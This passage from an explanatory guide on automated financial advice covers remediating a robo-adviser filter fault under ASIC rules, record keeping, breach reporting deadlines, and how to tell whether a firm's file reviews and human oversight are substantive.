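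| Trigger | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer fails a file and suspects the software | Rerun the case and search for similar clients | One working day |
| The rerun gives the same bad advice | Block clients with the same pattern of answers | Same day |
| Nobody can confirm the fault or rule it out | Block those clients until somebody can | Two working days |
| The fault is real but its reach is unknown | Suspend the whole tool | One hour |
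| A supplier changes the model without notice | Suspend until the standard tests pass | At once |

Any reviewer should be able to start a block without asking permission, but only someone who didn't write the fix should be able to lift it.

### Finding the other clients

The firm searches its records for everyone who reported card debt above half their savings and still received a portfolio. It finds 100 among the 20,000 clients it has advised since the question moved, and none in the year before, which supports the programmer's explanation. When a firm reads 1% of its files, one would expect about 100 faulty files to build up before it draws one.

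This search finds only clients who fit the firm's theory of the fault. To test both the theory and the repair, the firm can run all 20,000 cases through the repaired version overnight. The tool should turn away the 100 and give the other 19,900 the same advice as before. If anyone else's result changes, either the fault affected more clients than the firm thought or the repair has broken something. The firm should also run its usual scenarios before it resumes automated advice.

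A rerun can't show whether the rule was right. A client with $8,000 in savings and $3,900 on a card at 21% would pass the repaired filter, but would probably still do better to pay off the card. An adviser needs to decide whether "half their savings" was a sensible limit. If it wasn't, the look-back has to include clients like this one too.

Next, the firm has to find out what happened to the 100 clients. Its trading records show that 27 never invested. The questionnaire didn't ask about interest rates, so staff have to contact the other 73. Nine of them had interest-free cards and lost nothing. The remaining 64 lost $40,000 between them, which averages $400 across all 100 affected clients, the figure used above.

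### When nobody kept the old version

The firm could have found these 100 clients without the old software, because the files hold their answers and recommendations. But it would have struggled to prove why the filter failed, or to check whether the same version had other faults.

Missing records are a bigger problem with a language model. Suppose that a year ago somebody deleted the model's instruction to consider debts and kept no dated copy. About 100 clients a year have debts like the tenant's. With a dated copy, reviewers would read only the 100 files from after the change, which would take 50 hours. Without one, they wouldn't know when the fault started within the seven years for which Australian firms must keep advice records, so they would have to read 700 files, which would take 350 hours.

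If the firm also failed to keep the text that clients received, reading the files won't show which clients got bad advice. The firm would have to ask clients for their copies, or assume that all 700 got bad advice. At $400 each, that assumption would cost $280,000 instead of $40,000.

| Record | What the firm can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The client's answers, as entered | Search for others in the same position |
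| Each version of the rules, with dates | Rerun old cases and date the fault |
| Model version, settings, instructions and any documents the model looked up | Try to reproduce a language model's advice |
| The text the client received | Judge what the client was told |
| What the client bought and sold | Calculate the loss |

A firm can't store a model it rents, so when a supplier announces that it will withdraw a version, the firm should run its standard scenarios on that version one last time and save the answers. The firm also needs continued access to any logs the supplier holds. ASIC's *Response to submissions on CP 247* (2016) describes a proposal to make clear that advice firms must have access to their records for as long as they have to keep them. The contract should therefore guarantee access even after the firm changes supplier.

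### Telling clients and compensating them

ASIC's *Information Sheet 259* explains when an Australian firm must notify clients, investigate and pay. All four of these conditions have to hold:

- The firm gave a retail client personal advice on a relevant product, which includes funds but not basic bank accounts or general insurance.
- There are reasonable grounds to believe that a significant breach of a core duty, gross negligence or serious fraud has occurred.
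- There are reasonable grounds to suspect that the client has lost money or will lose money as a result.
- There are reasonable grounds to suspect that the client has a legally enforceable right to recover the loss.

The loss doesn't have to be large. At first the invented firm can't tell which of the 100 clients lost money, so it should write to all of them. If it confirmed the fault on day 0 and finished investigating on day 60, these would be the latest dates for each step:

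| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 | Report the breach to ASIC |
| 30 | Write to the affected clients and start the investigation |
| 70 | Tell them the outcome, including those who lost nothing |
| 90 | Pay those who lost money |

The law requires the firm to finish the investigation as soon as reasonably practicable, but sets no fixed time limit. The firm can deal with clients at different speeds, so it could pay the tenant while waiting for others to reply. She should probably come first, because she will soon need $5,000 for her move. A firm that fails to comply can face a civil penalty, and failing to keep adequate records of the process is a criminal offence.

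Mondaq's *Review and remediation key messages from ASIC's recent Regulatory Guide 256* explains that the aim under ASIC's older remediation guide was to put clients in the position they would have been in without the misconduct. For the tenant, that depends on what she would have done instead. The table shows her loss after six months at the interest rates from the worked file.

| Portfolio return after charges | Loss if she would have repaid the card | Loss if she would have left the money in savings |
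|---|---|---|
| −5% | $1,070 | $560 |
| +3% | $430 | None |
| +10% | None | None |

The firm could argue for the last column, because a working filter would only have turned her away, and she might then have done nothing. The middle column seems fairer, because repaying the card was the suitable course and the failure of the firm's tool is the only reason she can't prove what she would have done.

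Her compensation therefore depends on how the funds performed after the advice, although the file's grade doesn't. Besides paying compensation, the firm can help her move her money to a more appropriate product.

Remediations that began on or after 27 September 2022 have to follow Regulatory Guide 277, according to ASIC's *RG 256 Client review and remediation conducted by advice licensees* (2016). ASIC's information sheet, last updated in December 2023, still refers readers to the older Regulatory Guide 256. One difference between the guides concerns settlement deeds, in which a client typically accepts a payment and gives up further claims. ASIC used to consider them appropriate and now considers them problematic, though sometimes necessary (the law firm Mallesons' *New regulatory guidance on consumer remediation*).

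Betterment didn't contact everyone affected by its joint-trust error, though that may seem an obvious step. Delay can also be a breach in itself. ASIC's *Breach reporting by AFS licensees and credit licensees* (2023) gives the example of a firm that takes a "go slow" approach to repaying customers because its revenue has fallen, and says the firm must report the delay as well.

### Reporting to ASIC

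The invented firm would almost certainly have to report the filter fault. A breach is significant if it is likely to cause material loss, and ASIC says firms should add up the losses of everyone affected. In one of its examples, a pension trustee overcharged more than 70,000 members by less than $80 each, and the total of over $5 million made the breach significant. One person's loss can also be material, depending on their finances, and $1,070 is a lot to someone with $8,000.

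The 30-day limit in 255.115 is still current. ASIC's *Reportable situations for AFS and credit licensees* adds that the 30 days also start if the firm is reckless about whether reasonable grounds exist, so it can't gain time by not looking. The argument that one reviewer's grade is only an opinion is very weak once the firm has reproduced the fault and has a list of 100 clients.

Since 27 June 2025, ASIC has required firms to report an investigation into a possible significant breach only if it lasts more than 60 days, instead of 30, according to Allens' *ASIC provides relief for licensees under the reportable situations regime* (2025). A firm that already has reasonable grounds to believe it has a significant breach must still report within 30 days. ASIC's breach reporting guide still mentioned 30-day investigations in a few places until October 2026 (ASIC's *Regulatory tracker 2026* (2026)),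 so older copies can mislead.

ASIC also exempted some small breaches if the firm fixes them within 60 days of their first occurrence, no more than 10 consumers are affected and the total loss is no more than $1,000. The filter fault fails all three tests. Most systematic errors in automated advice probably would too, because even a rare one can run for months before a reviewer sees it.

### Near-misses and later tests

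A near-miss is a fault that the firm catches before it harms anyone. If a scenario test had exposed the broken filter the day before launch, the firm would have had no clients to compensate and probably nothing to report to ASIC.

The FCA wants firms to report some of these cases. In a speech on 19 October 2026, its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said that incident reporting should cover significant AI failures and near-misses, and called near-miss reporting for AI agents a regulatory priority. Legal 500 report that the existing rules on major incidents "will extend" to these cases, which suggests a future change, but The Paypers report that firms' reporting "must extend" to them. Neither account gives a start date or defines "significant". Rusu was speaking about AI agents that act for customers, so it isn't clear that the reporting would cover a robo-adviser with fixed rules.

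Near-miss reports could be very useful where many firms rent the same model. A firm that catches a bad update in testing knows only about its own tool, but a regulator with five such reports could warn the other firms. Firms may test less if every failed test means paperwork, so a high threshold for "significant" would be sensible. In the meantime, a British firm could keep a log of near-misses that records the date, the version, the cause and how the firm caught each one.

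Whether or not a fault reached clients, the firm should add it to the scenarios it runs after every change and plant versions of it in seeded files. It should also check whether the same cause has produced other faults. The invented firm's programmer broke one filter by moving a question, but any other rule that reads an answer from the old screen could have the same problem. Paired tests on each answer would show which rules no longer respond to it.

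## How to tell whether a firm's reviews are substantive

A firm can have a qualified person read 200 files a year and fill in a form for each one, and still be running what ASIC calls a "tick-a-box" exercise. Few firms set out to do this, and a review programme is more likely to start well and get worse over several years through decisions that each seemed reasonable at the time.

### How a review programme decays

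Suppose the invented firm hires an experienced adviser to read its 200 files. In the first year she writes a page about each client. Her manager finds the pages hard to compare, so he asks for a form. Questions about documents, such as "Did the client receive the fee document?", are easier to write than "Is this portfolio right for the client?" because they have definite answers. Each year somebody adds a few more questions about documents, and the question about the advice ends up as one box on the last page.

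Next, the firm sets the reviewer a target of four files a week, because managers can count closed files but not good judgements. Reviewing four files takes her two hours. If she fails one, she has to ring the client, rerun the case and answer the programmers' objections. If that takes another four hours, a single failure triples the time she spends on files that week, and the extra work doesn't count towards her target.

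A reviewer's manager may also be responsible for selling the service. If he asks for more evidence whenever she fails a file and never when she passes one, she will probably start passing the borderline cases, even if he never tells her to.

The board sees only the pass rate. If 5% of the firm's advice is unsuitable and a reviewer recognises 60% of those cases, she fails 3% of files and reports a pass rate of 97%. If pressure then cuts her recognition rate to 40%, the pass rate rises to 98%. The advice is no better, but the board thinks it has improved and has no reason to ask questions.

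### The case for checklists

Checklists have advantages, though. They let a firm compare two reviewers, or this year's results with last year's. If a client complains, the firm can show that it asked the same questions about everyone. Unstructured judgement also varies a lot. The law professors who graded the same essays without a scoring guide often disagreed. If a firm relied on unstructured judgement, a client's compensation could depend on who read the file.

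Checklists are also quick. If each takes five minutes, the hypothetical firm could check 1,200 files in the 100 hours it now spends on 200. If a fault affects 0.5% of clients and the checklist always catches it, the larger sample would raise the chance of finding at least one case from 63% to 99.8%.

Cost is a weak argument for tick-box review of automated advice. Software can check overnight whether all 20,000 files are complete, so it makes little sense to pay a qualified adviser to do the same for 1,200 of them. A checklist with no question about suitability also won't catch unsuitable advice, however many files the firm reviews. Consistency is a much better argument, but it supports any structured form, including one that asks whether the advice fits the client and requires a written reason. ASIC came to a similar view after inspecting firms' own reviews.

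### How ASIC checked firms' own audits

ASIC's *Financial advice* (2017), also known as Report 515, examined how AMP and Australia's four largest banks oversaw their human advisers. To test the audits, ASIC picked 40 advisers from ten of the 35 advice firms these institutions owned. For each adviser, it took four client files that the firms' own auditors had already assessed, 160 in total. Half came from routine audits in the previous 12 months and half from audits that ASIC had ordered for the project.

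ASIC's analysts, or an outside expert it had hired, then read each file in full and compared their findings with the auditor's. They counted a file as compliant if the adviser had shown that they acted in the client's best interests, gave appropriate advice, and put the client's interests ahead of their own.

By this standard, 131 of the 160 files were non-compliant, and the firms' auditors missed at least one problem in each. The 29 audits that ASIC called effective were all of files with nothing wrong. The table shows what the auditors recorded for the 131 non-compliant files.

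| Auditor's record | Failed all three duties | Failed one or two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found some non-compliance | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Commented on some issues but found no non-compliance | 49 | 23 | 72 |
| Neither | 29 | 11 | 40 |
| Total | 92 | 39 | 131 |

ASIC described the 91 audits in the first two rows as "partially effective", which seems generous. In 72 of them, the auditor noticed something but didn't conclude that the adviser had failed to comply. Auditors found non-compliance in only 19 of the 131 files, or 15%. The rate was about the same for the worst files (15%) as for the others (13%).

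ASIC thought 127 of the 131 cases called for corrective action, such as training for the adviser or compensation for the client. The auditors had recommended action in 80. Since they found non-compliance in only 19, they must often have recommended action without recording a breach. A firm that works this way can report a very high pass rate even when many of its files are faulty.

These figures don't show how common bad advice was in Australia, because ASIC deliberately included files with poor audit results and the 160 files were a tiny part of the firms' work. ASIC drew no conclusions about whether clients had lost money, and none of the failings was serious enough for formal action against the adviser. In some cases the advice may have been fine but the adviser hadn't recorded the evidence.

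### Why the auditors missed so much

The forms were part of the problem because most had no direct question about whether the advice was appropriate. Some had a question about whether the adviser had disclosed conflicts of interest, but didn't properly cover whether the adviser had put the client's interests first. An auditor could therefore answer every question correctly and still miss a failure in either area. The auditors weren't reliable at routine checks either, and commonly passed files with incomplete documents.

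ASIC thought some auditors might lack the skill to find problems, but doubted that this fully explained why they missed them. In routine audits, auditors missed every problem in 37% of the non-compliant files, compared with 23% in audits that ASIC had ordered. Auditors may well take more care when they know a regulator will read their work. But each percentage comes from only 60 to 70 files, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 30 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. ASIC also mentioned a lack of training and of staff as possible causes.

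Some auditors dealt with gaps in a client's file by having the adviser fill them. In one case, the adviser had kept no proper record of meetings with a client, and the auditor recommended writing notes from memory. ASIC saw auditors make such recommendations as late as 12 months after the advice, and often nobody consulted the client about the changes. ASIC accepted that an adviser might need to add a late note, dated when it was written, but wanted the client to confirm it. It also wanted the original failing to stay on the audit record and count towards the rating.

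Eight of the ten firms didn't routinely keep a copy of the file as it stood on the day of the audit. One reason they gave was that copies would cost too much and take too long. Without a copy, nobody can later check whether the auditor missed something or the file changed after the audit.

As part of its remedy, ASIC published a better checklist, with template questions that follow the legal duties. It said auditors must also use professional judgement to record why an adviser passes or fails each step.

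### What carries over to automated advice

Review forms have almost the same problem when the advice is automated. The file of the tenant with the card debt passed a document checklist because the checklist didn't cover whether the advice suited her. Reviewers of automated advice are also likely to take more care when they expect somebody to check their work, since this effect doesn't depend on who wrote the advice.

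Missing paperwork should be less common, but old files can still change, even when nobody means to tamper with them. Suppose the archive keeps only the client's answers and rebuilds the Statement of Advice whenever someone opens the file. If the firm corrects its template in May, a client who got a misleading document in March will appear to have received the corrected version. The firm should save the original document, and a company that runs on software can hardly claim that copies cost too much.

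### The FCA on meaningful oversight

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in financial firms' use of AI, including some on human oversight. Its warnings are similar to what ASIC found. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA warns that adding human review doesn't automatically reduce risk. Firms can come to rely on manual review and feel falsely reassured while faults in the model or its governance remain.

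Mondaq (2026) reports that the FCA wants firms that depend on a person stepping in to prevent poor outcomes to consider whether to change the model or how they use it. If file reviews find the same fault every quarter, compensating only the clients whose files were reviewed isn't enough.

The National Law Review lists the FCA's examples of good practice, which include trained oversight staff, clear escalation routes, and human oversight that is meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise. Some firms had started using AI tools before they set up governance, so when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions. Mondaq adds that compliance, risk and audit staff need enough expertise to challenge the AI and enough authority to intervene.

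The Paypers reports that the FCA praised a firm for having an independent ethics panel review proposed uses of AI before launch. Such a panel is probably useful, but it can't tell from a proposal whether the finished tool will give good advice. The FCA criticised other firms for not adapting their monitoring as their systems changed. An example would be a firm that replaced a decision tree with a language model but kept using the old review form.

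Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the examples create no new requirements. They cover AI that a firm builds, buys, finds embedded in another system or gives to staff to support their decisions, so they seem to include AI file checks. The warning about false reassurance applies equally to a robo-adviser that follows fixed rules.

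A firm could easily copy the phrase "meaningful human oversight" into its policy and change nothing. Data protection law offers a more definite test.

### Meaningful human involvement in data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a firm can't avoid this rule through token human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

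The UK had the same rule until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

The EU and UK tests of human involvement are similar, but the consequences of failing them differ. EU law broadly prohibits solely automated decisions of this kind unless an exception applies. UK law generally allows them with safeguards, but keeps tighter restrictions for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health data. Those restrictions could affect an advice tool that asks about illness.

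File review fails both tests, because reviewers never read most files and read the rest too late to influence the advice. A firm can therefore say that it checks the quality of its service, but not that a human took part in each client's advice.

It is less clear whether the advice counts as a significant decision, since a client can ignore a recommendation. A tool that invests the money automatically is probably more likely to count as making one. Where the rules apply, clients can usually ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision. A file reviewer could handle these requests if the firm lets the reviewer change the outcome, but this helps only clients who ask.

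Even where data protection law doesn't apply, its criteria are useful for judging a file reviewer. A reviewer who sees only a summary of the file, couldn't have given the advice themselves, or can't get a bad result changed is unlikely to be doing a substantive review.

### What an outsider can ask for

Outsiders such as board members, insurers, auditors or potential buyers of the firm should ask for review records from before anybody knew they were coming, in case the reviewers have been more careful since. They also need to know how the firm chose which files to review, because a 98% pass rate in a random sample means something different from 98% among the riskiest cases.

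Every worrying sign in the table below could have an innocent explanation.

| Evidence to request | Worrying sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end times of each review | Most reviews take a few minutes | The cases are simple and the facts fit on one screen |
| Comments on 50 passed files | The same sentence appears again and again | Fixed rules gave similar clients the same advice |
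| Results from seeded files and outside re-reviews | Reviewers pass nearly everything and miss most planted faults | The planted faults were unusually hard |
| Changes to the tool, with the reason for each | None came from a file review | Scenario tests caught the faults first |
| A log of who has blocked advice, and when | No reviewer has ever done it | No fault has called for it |
| Reporting lines, bonus terms and changed grades | Sales managers set reviewers' pay or overrule them | The firm is too small for a separate team |
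| Copies of files from the day of review | There are none, or they don't match the current files | Staff corrected a filing error and kept a note of it |

An outsider can usually find out which explanation is right. For review times, they can compare the minutes spent with the length of the file. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word file takes 20 minutes just to read, so a reviewer who finishes in six has skipped most of it. Long times are weaker evidence that the reviewer read the file, because it can stay open while they do something else.

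To test the comments, the outsider can take ten of them, remove anything that identifies the client, and ask a colleague to match them to the ten files. Someone guessing would get one right on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time. If the colleague does no better than guessing, the comments contain very little that is specific to each client. However, a comment that only summarises the file would pass this test, so the outsider should also check whether the reviewer explained in each comment why the advice suits the client.

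The best way to check changes to the tool is to pick one that is said to have come from a review and trace it through the firm's records. These should include the failed file, the new software version, and a list of other clients the firm checked for the same fault. Such records are hard to invent afterwards. If a fault keeps appearing in failed files and nobody has changed the tool, the reviewers may be doing good work that the firm ignores.

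A firm can easily exaggerate its reviewers' authority in a policy document, so the outsider should talk to a reviewer without their manager in the room and ask what they would do if they found the tenant's file at four o'clock on a Friday. "I'd block everyone with card debt and ring the head of compliance" is a much better answer than "I'd raise it at the monthly meeting". The reviewer can then demonstrate the block on a test client.

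If the log of changed grades shows that managers turned ten fails into passes last year and no passes into fails, they may be protecting the pass rate. Or they may be correcting reviewers' mistakes, as the FCA had to do with some of its own findings in its 2017 review. The outsider should read the reasons for the changes and, for a few of them, the files too.

Seeded files and outside re-reviews deserve the most weight because they measure whether reviewers find faults. The other evidence mainly shows whether the conditions for good reviewing exist, and it helps explain a bad result on either test.

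### Two firms with a 98% pass rate

Two hypothetical firms, A and B, each advised 20,000 clients last year, read 200 random files and failed four of them. An outsider gives each firm's reviewers 20 sound files mixed with 20 that contain planted faults, using the same kinds of fault for both firms. The outsider also has an independent adviser re-read 60 random files that each firm had passed.

| Evidence | Firm A | Firm B |
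|---|---|---|
| Typical time per file | 27 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Passed files with a stock comment | 15% | 70% |
| Reviewers report to | Head of compliance | Head of sales |
| Planted faults found | 6 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Sound files wrongly failed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Unsuitable advice among 60 passed files | 3 | 0 |
| Changes to the tool after file reviews, past two years | 0 | 3 |
| Who can block advice | Head of product | Any reviewer |

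When the outsider opens Firm A's review form, they find 70 questions about documents and one about suitability. The reviewers' comments summarise the file neatly but give no reasons. Firm A still looks better in the first three rows, because its reviewers take their time, write a new comment for nearly every client and don't report to sales.

Firm B's tool only helps clients choose between five funds, and it follows fixed rules. The client's answers and the recommendation fit on one screen, so 12 minutes may well be enough for a review. Most of the stock comments are on the files of clients who gave nearly identical answers.

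The planted faults separate the firms, because a gap of 6 against 17 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The re-read files are less conclusive. Two equally good firms could easily produce three faults and none. Even with no faults in 60 re-read files, up to about 5% of the files that Firm B passed could contain unsuitable advice.

Neither firm wrongly failed a sound file, so the outsider can estimate the true fault rate by dividing the share of failed files by the recognition rate. This gives 6.7% for Firm A (2% ÷ 0.30), or about 1,330 clients, and 2.4% for Firm B (2% ÷ 0.85), or about 470. Both estimates are rough because they rest on four failed files and 20 planted faults, but the re-read files support the figure for Firm A. Three faults in 60 suggest about ten among its 196 passed files. Adding the four it failed makes 14 in 200, or 7%.

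Firm A should rewrite the form around suitability, leave the document checks to software, and give its reviewers the power to block advice. It should also re-read the 136 passed files that the independent adviser didn't cover, which would take 68 hours at half an hour each. Retraining the reviewers would be premature, because they may be capable of judging advice when the form requires it.

Firm B's reviewers are doing well, but they report to the head of sales. That may work only because the current head of sales is conscientious, and a successor might not be. Firm B should move the reviewers to another manager now, while nobody is arguing about a failed file.
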